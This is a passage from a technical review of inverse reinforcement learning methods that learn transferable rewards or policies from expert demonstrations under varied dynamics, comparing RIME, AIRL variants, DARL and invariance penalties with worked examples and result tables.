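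Other researchers share parts of a model across tasks rather than across dynamics. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) builds on AIRL to do this. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nearly reverses AIRL-ME's setup, since its tasks all have the same source dynamics but each has its own reward. The method looks for a small set of functions that can be combined to build every reward. It then predicts how an agent would do each task under known target dynamics.

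### One policy for several experts

RIME, the method of Chae and colleagues, learns one policy instead of one reward. The policy trains in all N environments without being told which one it is in. For every pair of environments i and j, a discriminator Dᵢⱼ compares the learner's behavior in environment i with the expert demonstrations from environment j, so N environments need N² discriminators. Discriminators for the same learner environment can share all their layers except the last, which saves computation and barely changes the results.

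When the learner takes action a in state s in environment i, its reward is

minⱼ [−log(1 − Dᵢⱼ(s,a))].

The learner's reward is the lowest of the rewards from the N experts' discriminators. For example, if two discriminators output 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 1.61 and 0.22, and the learner gets 0.22. The learner therefore gets a high reward only for behavior that none of the discriminators can easily distinguish from an expert's.

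The rule suits tasks where one way of moving works reasonably well under all the dynamics. When the experts do opposite things in the same state, the rule can only produce a compromise. In the two-exit example, a policy that isn't given x would choose each action half the time.

### Can a policy be recovered from mixed data?

Chae and colleagues designed RIME this way because they thought that matching occupancy measures, as GAIL does, might fail with several environments. In a single environment, policies and achievable occupancy measures correspond one to one. For N environments, they write a system of equations for the average occupancy measure, which has N|S||A| unknowns (one for each environment, state and action) but only |S||A| equations. They conclude that one policy might correspond to many averages, so the policy is not guaranteed to be recoverable.

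But the count leaves out equations. Each environment has its own |S||A| equations, which determine how often a given policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy therefore has only one average. For a policy that can't observe the dynamics, recovering it from that average is also easy:

π(a|s) = ρ̄(s,a) / Σ_a' ρ̄(s,a').

The policy has the same action probabilities in every environment, so we can recover them in any state it visits by dividing the number of visits with each action by the total visits to that state. If the average data contain 30 visits to a state with action a and 20 with action b, the policy chooses a there 60% of the time.

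Mixing different experts causes the difficulty. The same division applied to their data gives π̄_E, the average policy from the pooled discriminator. In the two-exit example, this policy chooses each action half the time, although neither expert does. A blind learner may also be unable to reproduce the experts' average occupancy measure. In the example, it cannot match their 86% rate of reaching exit B.

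RIME's final algorithm doesn't avoid occupancy measures either. The original objective compares the learner's action probabilities with each expert's in the states the learner visits. The experts' policies aren't available there, only their demonstrations, so Chae and colleagues weight the demonstrations by how often the learner visits each state relative to the expert. They then set all the weights to 1, after finding that estimating them made almost no difference in most tasks. With weights of 1, the best discriminator is

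Dᵢⱼ(s,a) = ρ_Eʲ(s,a) / (ρ_πⁱ(s,a) + ρ_Eʲ(s,a)),

which again compares occupancy measures. RIME's results therefore can't be evidence that such comparisons don't work with several environments.

### RIME inside its training range

In their main experiments, Chae and colleagues changed gravity or mass for four simulated robots to 50% and 150% of normal. An expert for each setting supplied 50 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers then tested each policy at 5% intervals from 50% to 150%, without retraining it.

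For the gravity experiments, the table gives the mean return over that range, then the lowest return. RIME's closest competitor uses the same discriminators but picks the worst-matched expert after averaging over the learner's data from an environment, whereas RIME picks it at every state-action pair. The last two rows are single-policy versions of GAIL.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
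|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
| Same discriminators, worst expert chosen after averaging | 2,020 / 1,354 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,788 / 2,715 |
| One pooled discriminator | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| One discriminator per environment | 1,616 / 845 | 3,210 / 1,289 | 3,572 / 2,673 | 3,314 / 2,317 |

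Choosing the worst expert at every step accounted for most of the improvement on the hopper. Pairing every environment with every expert seems to have mattered more on the two-legged walker, because the method that chose the worst expert after averaging came close to RIME's performance there.

GAIL had a lower mean return on all four robots with a separate discriminator for each environment than with one pooled discriminator. This is probably because the policy can't observe which environment it is in, so it can't imitate two experts who act differently in the same state. AIRL-ME has a separate policy for each environment, so it doesn't face this conflict.

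The pooled discriminator did much better when the experts' environments were closer together. Adding a third expert at normal gravity raised its hopper return to 2,905 / 2,290, not far below RIME's 3,164 / 2,316. On the walker with three different masses, its mean return was slightly higher than RIME's (4,824 against 4,753), but its lowest return was worse. Pooling may work acceptably for imitation when experts in similar environments behave alike, even though it gives a bad reward.

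RIME also handled changes in gravity and mass together. Chae and colleagues trained it at the four combinations of 50% and 150% gravity and mass, then tested it throughout the range between them. On the hopper it scored 3,043 / 2,431, compared with 1,636 / 712 for the pooled discriminator. Cutting the demonstrations from 50 to 5 per expert lowered the hopper's score in the gravity tests to 2,323 / 1,754, while the ant's stayed about the same.

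These policies performed well at values between those used in training, but RIME has been less reliable in tests by other researchers. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it on five of their 20 versions of each robot. In unseen environments, it scored 53 on the hopper, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. It did slightly worse than random on the half-cheetah and a simulated swimmer. The researchers suspect their environments differed from one another much more than those in the original study did.

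Villin and colleagues also tested RIME in their small random worlds. When the training environments were about equally different, RIME's worst loss in unseen environments was 0.049, compared with 0.032 for a reward learned from evenly spread demonstrations. When the differences were uneven, RIME's worst loss was 0.245, compared with 0.196 for the reward from evenly spread demonstrations. RIME also did worse there than copying an expert's actions from one environment, which gave 0.200. A reward learned from actively chosen environments gave 0.126.

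The comparison favours the learned reward partly because it is used to train a new policy for each test environment, while RIME uses the same policy everywhere. RIME's policy is ready to run in a new environment, but if it is inadequate there, the user has no learned reward for training a new one.

### Penalizing correlations that change between experts

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* keeps one reward function but changes how the discriminator learns from different groups of experts, because pooling their demonstrations can make a habit look like part of the task. Suppose several people walk to the same destination, and most take the left-hand path because they like the view. A discriminator trained on all of them learns to treat taking the left-hand path as a sign of expertise. If someone later blocks that path, a new agent trained with the resulting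 reward may still head towards it.

The paper calls this a spurious correlation, and its remedy borrows a penalty from invariant risk minimization, a method for training classifiers on data from several sources. The demonstrations must come with labels saying which source e they belong to. Let f be the discriminator's score and Lₑ its classification loss on source e. The method multiplies f by a number w, which stays fixed at 1, and minimizes

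Σₑ [Lₑ(f) + λ(∂Lₑ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when making the score slightly stronger or weaker wouldn't improve the classification for that source. The penalty therefore favours scores that are the right strength for every source, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

For example, suppose the left-hand path accounts for 90% of the expert data from one source, 50% of the expert data from another, and 50% of the learner's data. Pooling the sources gives an expert rate of 70%, so the discriminator rewards that path. A higher score would classify the first source better, while a score of zero would classify the second better. Both derivatives are therefore nonzero, and the penalty pushes the reward for the path towards zero. If the expert rate were 90% in both sources, the same score would work best for both, and the reward could remain.

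The main experiments have limited relevance to randomized dynamics. The paper notes that sources of demonstrations might differ in their dynamics, starting states or experts' preferences, but it studies only preferences. For the simulated robots, the demonstrations came from ready-made policies, with random noise added to an action 30% of the time to make the behavior more varied. The physics changed only after the reward was learned and frozen, when new policies were trained on it.

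The table gives the true return of those new policies in tests that added random noise to the masses of the robot's parts. All the rewards come from AIRL. Those in the middle column were trained with a common smoothness penalty, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply and doesn't require knowing where each demonstration came from.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
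|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved on unpenalized AIRL for every robot. The results were similar when the test changed friction, the range of the joints or the range of the motors. But on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, the smoothness penalty achieved most or all of the same gain, so much of the benefit there may come from regularizing the discriminator, regardless of where the demonstrations came from. The humanoid is better evidence that invariance itself helps, because the smoothness penalty made its reward much worse.

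The unpenalized rewards were also a weak baseline. The walker's score of −3 suggests that its reward had failed altogether, rather than been upset by a moderate change in mass. The experiments used SAC both to learn the rewards and to train the new policies, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The comparison may also favour the invariance penalty because it uses each penalty's best strength for each robot, chosen from four nonzero values for invariance but only two for smoothness. The scores varied a lot between runs too, with a spread of 935 around the ant's 1,880.

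Applying the penalty across different dynamics would be a natural next step, but it wouldn't always keep the right part of the reward. In the original two-exit example, if the learner still acts at random, action a is a sign of the expert at x = 1 and of the learner at x = −1, so the penalty would discourage rewarding the action. Reaching exit B is an equally strong sign of the expert in both environments, so a reward for reaching it could stay.

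On the slippery floor, however, the expert heads for B 54% of the time instead of 86%. Reaching B is a weaker sign of expertise there than on the firm floor, so the penalty would also reduce the reward for B, even though the exit gives the same reward of 0.2 per step on both floors. A penalty on the classifier can't separate a change in the expert's behavior from a change in the true reward, and only the behavior changes with the dynamics. AIRL-ME's separate shaping terms allow for this difference in behavior.

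An earlier proposal, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), tries to remove information about the dynamics from the discriminator by training its intermediate output to carry as little information as possible about the next state. It doesn't assume a state-only reward. ADAIL's gradient reversal has a similar aim and a similar risk. Under deterministic dynamics, the state and action completely determine the next state, so removing all information about the next state would also remove much of the information about the current state and action that the reward needs.

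## What does randomization add to a state-only reward?

If an expert cares only about which states it reaches, one set of dynamics is enough in theory. AIRL's theorems guarantee that a state-only reward matches the true one up to a constant, as long as the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable and training reaches its optimum. If the expert also cares about its own actions, perhaps because some take more effort, no state-only reward is correct, but demonstrations under several dynamics can recover a reward that depends on both states and actions. Randomization should therefore matter most when the state-only assumption is false. The main experiment on robots instead tests whether several dynamics improve a reward that is already state-only.

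### When the true reward is state-only

The state-only restriction makes a learned reward less sensitive to the source dynamics, as *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) argues. It also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In the original two-exit example, the actions carry no reward, so a learner that knows this has only v to estimate. With 200 demonstrations at x = 1, the typical error in v is 0.20. Splitting the 200 evenly between x = 1 and x = 0.5 raises the error to 0.24, because the choice of action matters less at x = 0.5 and so reveals less about the exits. A learner that must also estimate d gets a typical error of 0.72 from the same split and would need about nine times as many demonstrations to reduce it to 0.24.

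When the state-only assumption holds, randomizing the expert's dynamics can slightly reduce accuracy, but it still protects against a bad choice of environment. If all 200 demonstrations came from x = 0.1, where the two actions have almost the same effect, the typical error would be 1.4. Collecting half of them at x = 1 instead would reduce the error to 0.28.

A second environment can also help when the first one's dynamics are not decomposable. On the checkerboard where every move changes the square's colour, a false bonus for white squares is undetectable. Demonstrations in a version with a "stay" action would show that the expert gets no extra reward for being on white squares.

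### Adding an action cost

Now suppose the expert's penalty for taking action a is 0.6 larger than for action b, perhaps because a takes more effort. The exit rewards are the same as before, so d = −0.6 and v = 1.8. At x = 1 the expert's log-odds of choosing a are −0.6 + 1.8 = 1.2, so it chooses a 77% of the time.

A state-only reward can't represent the cost, so d = 0 and the exits must account for all of the 1.2. Setting v = 1.2 fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it makes the reward difference between the exits 0.13 per step instead of 0.2. The learned reward therefore represents the expert's dislike of action a as a weaker preference for exit B.

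This causes a mistake at x = 0.2. The state-only reward gives log-odds of 0.2 × 1.2 = +0.24, so an agent that maximizes reward chooses a. The true log-odds are −0.6 + 0.2 × 1.8 = −0.24, so it should choose b. Action a reaches B 60% of the time there and b 40%, and the extra 20 percentage points aren't worth the effort. The agent earns 0.48 instead of 0.72.

Adding demonstrations at x = 0.5, where the expert's log-odds are 0.3, gives two equations:

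d + v = 1.2
d + 0.5v = 0.3

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.5v = 0.9, so v = 1.8 and d = −0.6, the true values. A state-only reward, which sets d = 0, cannot fit both equations, because the first then requires v = 1.2 and the second requires v = 0.6.

The table gives the probability that a softmax agent chooses a after training on each reward.

| Reward | x = 1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.2 | x = −1 |
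|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (also action-dependent, from x = 1 and x = 0.5) | 77% | 57% | 44% | 8% |
| State-only, from x = 1 | 77% | 65% | 56% | 23% |
| State-only, from x = 1 and x = 0.5 | 74% | 63% | 55% | 26% |
| Unrestricted AIRL score, from x = 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

In the third row, the most important one here, the learner uses both sets of demonstrations but keeps the reward state-only. The reward that makes the data most likely then has v of about 1.05, and it still leads to the wrong action at x = 0.2. The demonstrations from the second environment show that something is wrong, but the learner can't correct it unless the reward can depend on the action.

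Detecting the misfit also takes a fair amount of data. A state-only reward implies log-odds of 0.6 at x = 0.5, half those at x = 1, but the expert's log-odds there are 0.3. With 100 demonstrations in each environment, the typical error in this comparison is 0.23, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 250 in each, the gap would be about twice the typical error.

The state-only reward still has some use. A reward-maximizing agent should switch from a to b when x falls below 1/3. An agent trained on the state-only reward switches at 0, so it makes the wrong choice only when x is between 0 and 1/3. An agent trained on the unrestricted score, learned from the same single environment, never switches.

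### Should a shared reward take the action as an input?

Kleine Buening and colleagues keep AIRL-ME's shared reward state-only because an action's effects change with the dynamics. They take this argument from Fu and colleagues, who use a world much like the two-exit example to prove that transferable rewards must be state-only. In that world, a false reward gives the agent credit for an action instead of for the place it leads to, so it fails when two actions swap effects.

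That false reward was a substitute for the reward at the place itself, and the theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only. Its proof therefore doesn't cover an expert who actually finds one action more tiring. The proof also uses demonstrations from only one environment. An expert who demonstrated after the swap would choose the other action, which would rule out the false reward.

Two of the same researchers, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis, later contributed to a 2026 study by Villin and colleagues that instead uses rewards that depend on both the state and the action. Each of the study's random worlds draws the next state for every state-action pair afresh, so an action has no consistent effect across them. A state-action reward learned from ten sufficiently different worlds still transferred far better than one learned from a single world. The study's maze rewards the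 agent for choosing to wait on a goal square, and waiting has the same effect wherever the walls are.

A penalty for effort stays the same when friction or gravity changes, but it may change when motor strength is randomized, because the same command may then draw more power. A reward that took the motor's actual energy use as its input would avoid this problem. Adding the last action to the state keeps the reward formally state-only but doesn't remove the original ambiguity, because the reward can then still favour particular actions.

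The choice isn't always available either, because recordings of an expert may show where it went without showing its commands. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) learns from demonstrations that contain only states, collected under several combinations of dynamics and goals, and assumes that the true reward is state-only. Such data can still reveal a penalty on effort indirectly if the dynamics are known, since an expert that avoids a tiring action will reach different places. But inferring the penalty this way is harder than inferring it from recorded actions, especially when transitions are random.

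### Random environments against a single one

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran the main experiment on adding randomization to a state-only reward. They used a continuous maze, in which the agent collects three targets, and simulated robots in MuJoCo. Each task had 20 demonstration environments and 10 separate test environments, which differed in the maze's walls or in gravity and the robots' bodies.

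Each method received 50 expert trajectories:

- AIRL received all 50 from the unmodified base environment.
- DR-AIRL, the randomized version, received ten from the base environment and ten from each of four others chosen at random. In the maze it received five from each of ten environments. It then used AIRL-ME to learn one reward from all of them.
- ED-AIRL received the same numbers, but after the base environment it chose where the expert should demonstrate next by looking for environments in which its current reward seemed likely to do worst.

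The researchers applied the re-optimization test to each reward in every test environment. They also ran the finished policies of GAIL and behavioral cloning (BC), two imitation methods trained on the base environment. BC learns to predict the expert's action from the state.

The table gives average test scores with standard errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The averages cover ten runs for the robots and five for the maze.

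| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL (one environment) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| DR-AIRL (random environments) | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| ED-AIRL (chosen environments) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 |
| BC | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

(The paper's main table lists −6 for BC on the hopper, while its detailed table lists 27. The −6 looks like a copying error, since it matches GAIL's entry for the half-cheetah.)

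AIRL, DR-AIRL and ED-AIRL all learn state-only rewards, so the first two rows measure what randomization adds to that restriction, not how well it would work as a replacement.

Randomization helps most clearly on the hopper, where the gain of 22 points is nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The half-cheetah's gain is slightly larger, at 24 points, but is less than twice its standard error. The swimmer's gain of 9 points is about the size of its standard error, and the maze shows no gain. In the 20 demonstration environments, DR-AIRL beat AIRL by 21 points on the hopper, 19 in the maze, 11 on the half-cheetah and 5 on the swimmer.

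Extra expert data can't explain the gains, because every method had the same number of trajectories. In the maze, AIRL didn't improve much when it received more demonstrations from the base environment, while ED-AIRL kept improving until it had about 25 demonstrations.

### What several environments can fix in a state-only reward

In the maze, the expert collected the targets in the order right, middle, left, and AIRL learned a reward for collecting them in that order. A state-only reward can easily encode the expert's route because the state records which targets the agent has collected. If a wall blocks the right-hand target, AIRL's reward penalizes the agent for collecting the other two. ED-AIRL's reward favored no particular order and still encouraged the agent to collect the remaining targets when one was blocked.

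AIRL's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that training finds the correct score in every state. Fifty trajectories along much the same route miss most other states, so some of the benefit of randomization may come from demonstrating the expert's behavior in more states rather than from separating the reward from the physics.

Randomly chosen environments don't guarantee this variety. In one of the 20 demonstration mazes, the agent can't move, so the expert behaves like any other agent there. DR-AIRL draws nine environments besides the base one, so it includes this maze almost half the time and then wastes five of its 50 trajectories. In a smaller grid maze with three goals, Kleine Buening and colleagues gave a Bayesian method demonstrations from eight random layouts. It still didn't find all the goals, because the expert kept walking to the same one. These failures may help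 explain why DR-AIRL did no better than AIRL in the continuous maze, while ED-AIRL scored 71.

The true rewards in this experiment weren't strictly state-only either. The maze reward penalizes actions to encourage short paths, and the standard MuJoCo rewards penalize effort. All the learned rewards therefore had the same kind of misfit as in the action-cost example, and randomization couldn't remove it. We can't tell from the experiment how much this mattered.

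### Where imitation did better

On the swimmer, plain imitation scored much higher (BC 130, GAIL 110) than either version of reward learning (DR-AIRL 53, ED-AIRL 69). Changes in gravity and body shape barely affected the imitated swimming motion, so training a new policy offered little benefit and added the risk of learning from an imperfect reward.

A score of 130 also means that a policy copied from the base environment beat the expert in the test environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the expert in each environment for the same number of steps, and the swimmer experts in the altered environments may have needed more. If so, the multi-environment methods were learning from experts that were some way from optimal, which undermines the argument that several experts can identify the reward.

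Reward learning does worse on the ant, whose results appear only in the paper's appendix. Policies trained on the rewards from AIRL, DR-AIRL and ED-AIRL scored −97, −95 and −86 in testing, all far below random, while GAIL scored 75 and BC 69. AIRL is known not to work on the standard ant, and Fu and colleagues used a modified version. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the default settings to test whether using several environments would help, but it hardly did.

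### Keeping actions without randomizing the training

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, by Fan-Ming Luo, Xingchen Cao and Yang Yu, offers an alternative that keeps the action in the reward and trains in a single environment. Its method, DARL, hides information about the next state from the discriminator so that it can't build the source dynamics into a shaped reward.

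DARL starts from GAIL and adds two encoders, one for the state and one for the action. The discriminator sees only their output, z. Another network, q, learns to predict the next state s' from z. The encoders train together with the discriminator to minimize

(discriminator loss) + η·(E[log q(s'|z)] − E[log q(s̃'|z)]),

where s̃' is a next state taken from a different, randomly chosen step. If z reveals where the agent is going, q predicts the real next state much better than the random one, and the penalty is large. If z reveals nothing, the two predictions are equally good and the penalty is zero. The weight η sets how strongly DARL removes this information.

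In the two-exit example at x = 1, removing this information completely would destroy the reward. Action a leads to B, action b leads to A, and each exit leads back to itself, so a code with no information about the next state can't distinguish a from b, or A from B. The method relies on a value of η that removes enough information about the physics but keeps enough about the task.

Luo and colleagues found that DARL was sensitive to the choice of η. They used 0.0003 for the hopper and the two-legged walker, 0.01 for the half-cheetah and 1.0 for the ant, so the largest value was more than 3,000 times the smallest. On the half-cheetah, a reward learned with η = 0 could train a new policy under the original gravity, but the policy learned nothing when gravity changed. Setting η too high removed useful information. Without the true reward, it would be hard to tell which value works in the target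 dynamics.

### Reward consistency

Luo and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations under one gravity, then randomized gravity to test those rewards. They froze each reward and used it to train a new policy while gravity varied from episode to episode among 20 values between 5.3 and 18 (normal gravity is about 9.8).

They measured what they call reward consistency, the share of updates to the new policy after which its return moved in the same direction under the learned reward as under the true reward. A reward unrelated to the true one should score around 0.5.

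| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL with actions | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

DARL's rewards gave the right direction more than 90% of the time, while state-only AIRL was close to chance on three robots and well below it on the half-cheetah. Policies trained on DARL's rewards earned about as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster.

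One weakness of the measure is that it scores each learned reward on the policies that reward produces, so different rewards are tested on different policies. The comparisons are easy when a policy improves steadily, because both returns keep rising, but hard when it gets stuck, because the changes in return are then small and mostly random. Consistency is therefore partly another measure of whether training succeeded. It also ignores the size of each change, so a reward could score well by matching many tiny improvements even if it missed a large mistake.

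The poor AIRL scores also don't settle whether a reward should be state-only. AIRL's reward was a network with three hidden layers, whereas Fu and colleagues had used a linear function, and the extra flexibility may have made it easier to fit quirks of the training data. DARL takes different inputs from AIRL, but it also averages many discriminators. Comparing DARL with a version that took only states as input would have isolated the value of keeping actions.

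DARL did less well when Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity. On the ant, the new policy then had a much lower return than a GAIL policy moved straight from the original environment. They suspect that the ant's large number of state and action variables made it hard to remove the physics.

### Late discriminators misjudge early policies

DARL averages its discriminators to counter the forgetting that Fu and colleagues warned about, which can leave a new policy with poor guidance. Neither a state-only reward nor randomized dynamics directly addresses this forgetting.

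Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on the half-cheetah. They trained GAIL and saved its discriminator every five rounds. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, from its first clumsy attempts to its best running. They then scored all the data with each saved discriminator. Discriminators from early in training classified the clumsy data accurately, but those from the end often misclassified it as the expert's and gave it higher rewards than the good running.

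DARL saves a discriminator every five rounds over 500 rounds of training and averages the rewards from all 100. Larger collections generally worked better. Another option is to keep the data from all earlier policies and continue training the discriminator on it. When Luo and colleagues did this with GAIL, reward consistency rose from 0.26 to 0.65 on the ant, from 0.60 to 0.74 on the walker and from 0.70 to 0.75 on the hopper, but it fell from 0.63 to 0.33 on the half-cheetah.

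The problem also complicates the comparison between AIRL and DR-AIRL. Several environments give the discriminators more varied behavior to learn from, since the policies may improve at different speeds. This could make the shared reward better at scoring policies early in training, which might explain part of the hopper's 22-point gain. Retraining in the base environment alone would help separate the two explanations.

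### The missing comparison

A designer with a fixed number of demonstrations must decide whether to restrict the reward to states, vary the dynamics, or do both. No published robot experiment appears to compare a state-action reward learned from several dynamics with a state-only reward learned from one. Fu et al. and Luo et al. compare different reward inputs in a single training environment, and Kleine Buening et al. compare different numbers of environments using only state-only rewards.

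Villin and colleagues come closest to answering this question, though they learned a state-action reward. In their experiment on random worlds, learning the reward from ten about equally different environments instead of one cut the worst loss from 0.18 to 0.03. Copying the expert's actions from one environment, without learning a reward, gave 0.15, which was better than using the reward learned from one environment. The test was fairly demanding because the training worlds were deterministic and the unseen ones were stochastic.

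The experiments didn't include a state-only reward, which would have been at a disadvantage because the true reward assigned a separate random number to each of the 100 state-action pairs, so the action mattered as much as the state. In many robot tasks, by contrast, the reward depends mostly on where the robot goes, with a small deduction for effort.

The size of that deduction should affect the choice. In the two-exit example, an action cost of 0.6 meant that the state-only reward led to the wrong exit for any x between 0 and 0.33. With a cost of 0.06, this would happen only for x between 0 and 0.03. That error is far too small to justify collecting the demonstrations needed to estimate the cost accurately enough to fix it.

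## What happens when the randomized range misses the target dynamics?

Designers usually choose the training range before they know exactly where someone will use the reward, so the target dynamics can fall outside it. A correct reward still works there because an engineer can use it to train a new policy in the target, whereas a finished policy is used without retraining. A learned reward with small errors falls between these two cases, because it may work throughout the training range but fail outside it.

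The expert and the learner can also have different ranges. In Lu and Tompson's CartPole experiment, for instance, the learner's range included negative forces but the expert's did not.

### Four ways to miss

In the simplest case, the target has a more extreme value of a parameter that varied during training. A robot might train with friction between 0.5 and 1.5 and then work on a floor with friction 3. Its policy has to extrapolate, which neural networks do unreliably. A correct reward still applies at the new friction, so retraining the policy there is enough. If the reward contains errors, their effect tends to grow as the target moves further from the training range.

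A change in dynamics can also reverse an action's effect, as when someone wires a motor backwards. Lu and Tompson point out that after a large enough change, the demonstrated actions may no longer solve the task. In pole balancing, a policy that can't detect the reversal pushes the pole over. A reward for keeping the pole upright is still correct, so a new policy trained on it learns to push the opposite way, whereas a reward for the original pushes would train a policy to knock the pole over.

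Sometimes the parameter that changes is one that nobody varied. In the two-exit example, the demonstrations might cover every x from −1 to 1 while the floor at exit B always stays firm. A false reward that gives 1.8 for entering B and nothing for staying there would then predict the expert's choice at every x. But on the slippery floor, where the agent collects 0.2 once and slides to A, entering B is worth only 0.18. An agent trained on the false reward would still choose B over another exit worth 0.5, and demonstrations at more values of x would not expose the mistake. A state-only reward of 0.2 at B gives the right answer on both floors, so whether the reward fails depends on its form. The policy is likely to fail if the change calls for different actions. For example, ADAIL's policy adapts using only estimates of gravity and friction, so it cannot represent a longer leg.

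Finally, the target can lead to states that no training run visited. The learned reward and the policy are both guesses there, and retraining can make the reward's errors more harmful because it optimizes the new policy for high learned reward. If the target opens a third exit where the true reward is −1 per step but the reward network outputs 0.3, the new agent will learn to prefer it to the 0.2 at B. *Learning When to Stop* similarly notes that if the expert visits entirely different states in two environments, even unlimited demonstrations from one don't determine its policy in the other.

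Retraining helps with the other misses because the results of a policy's actions depend on the dynamics. The reward specifies which results are worth having, and trial and error in the target shows which actions now produce them. If the retraining happens in an inaccurate simulator of the target, the new policy can still fail on the real machine, even with a correct reward.

### How the width of the range affects errors

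In the two-exit example, the expert's true log-odds of choosing action a are 1.8 at x = 1 and 1.44 at x = 0.8. Suppose the learner's estimates are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, at 1.7 and 1.54. Errors of this size are typical with about 820 demonstrations at x = 1 and 650 at x = 0.8. The learner then solves

d + v = 1.7
d + 0.8v = 1.54

and gets v = 0.8 and d = 0.9. At x = −1, this reward gives log-odds of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so an agent that maximizes reward chooses a and walks to the worthless exit.

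If the second set of demonstrations comes from x = 0 instead, the true log-odds there are 0. The same errors give estimates of 1.7 and 0.1, so d = 0.1 and v = 1.6. The log-odds at x = −1 are then −1.5, and the agent correctly chooses b.

The table gives the probability that a softmax agent trained on each reward chooses a.

| Reward | x = 0.9 | x = 0.5 | x = 0 | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 83% | 71% | 50% | 14% |
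| Estimated from x = 1 and x = 0.8 | 83% | 79% | 71% | 52% |
| Estimated from x = 1 and x = 0 | 82% | 71% | 52% | 18% |

Between the two training values, the error in the predicted log-odds never exceeds 0.1, however close together the values are. Outside that range, the maximum error depends on how far the target is from the range, relative to the range's width. The error can reach 0.3 at one width past the end, and each further width adds 0.2. If the training values are 0 and 1, a target at x = −1 is one width away. If they are 0.8 and 1, the same target is nine widths away, and the error can reach 1.9, which is enough to reverse the expert's preference.

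Not every error does this. If the two estimates from the narrow range were 1.9 and 1.34, the learner would get d = −0.9 and v = 2.8. The agent would choose correctly at x = −1 but wrongly between x = 0 and about 0.32.

Restricting the reward to states also helps here, as long as the true reward is state-only. With d fixed at 0, a least-squares fit to the estimates 1.7 and 1.54 gives a v of about 1.79. The agent then chooses correctly at every x, so the narrow range is wide enough.

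These cases correspond to two guarantees from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. One covers global transfer from two experts in very different dynamics, and the other covers local transfer from a single expert. The single-expert bound is proportional to the larger of two terms, the fitting error term and a term for the difference between source and target dynamics, measured by principal angles. More demonstrations reduce only the fitting error term.

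The demonstrations at x = 1 and x = 0.8 qualify for the global guarantee because the two dynamics differ. But with errors of 0.1, the learned reward behaves more like one learned from a single expert. It leads to the right action at every positive x and the wrong one at every negative x.

### Policies outside their training range

Chae and colleagues trained RIME, which learns one policy from several experts, at 50% and 150% of normal gravity or mass, then tested it from 10% to 230% in steps of 5%. They give the results outside 50–150% only as curves, and all the scores in their tables come from inside that range. Their evidence that RIME is robust is therefore mainly about interpolation.

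The single-environment policies show more clearly what happens outside the training conditions. A GAIL policy trained only at 50% gravity, or only at 150%, performed well only near that value. The hopper policies worked in a very narrow range, while the ant was less sensitive. Hopper experts trained separately at 50%, 100% and 150% gravity scored 3,717, 3,818 and 3,620, so the hopper's GAIL policies failed because they couldn't cope with the change in gravity, not because hopping had become much harder.

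Chae and colleagues list no experts below 50% or above 150% gravity, so a low score at 230% could mean either that the policy extrapolated badly or that the robot can barely hop under that gravity. Telling which would require an expert trained at 230%.

A range miss does not fully explain RIME's poor scores in the experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, because RIME did even worse in the environments its demonstrations came from than in the test environments. On the half-cheetah, it scored −21 in the demonstration environments and −11 in the test environments. In the continuous maze, it scored −105 and −52, respectively.

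Lu and Tompson trained ADAIL without a 5-by-5 block of cells from their grid of gravity and friction values. The block included the source dynamics, so the learner never trained under the dynamics in which the expert had demonstrated. On the half-cheetah, the policy largely generalized to the block when it received the true gravity and friction, though it did somewhat worse there. The dynamics posterior, the network that estimates those parameters, made larger errors inside the block. The policy did worse with these estimates than with the true values, so the main failure was in estimating the dynamics.

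This is a milder test than moving past the edge of the range. The source has a horizontal gravity of 0, in the middle of a range from −3 to 3, so the block is more like a gap within the range than an extension beyond it. Lu and Tompson note that their policy works without further training only where the dynamics posterior is effective.

None of the learner's data in this test came from the expert's dynamics, which should have made it easy for the discriminator to tell the learner's data from the expert's by their physics. The policy still learned, and Lu and Tompson credit the dynamics-invariant discriminator. But they don't report the same test without gradient reversal, so its contribution is unclear.

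### Rewards outside their training range

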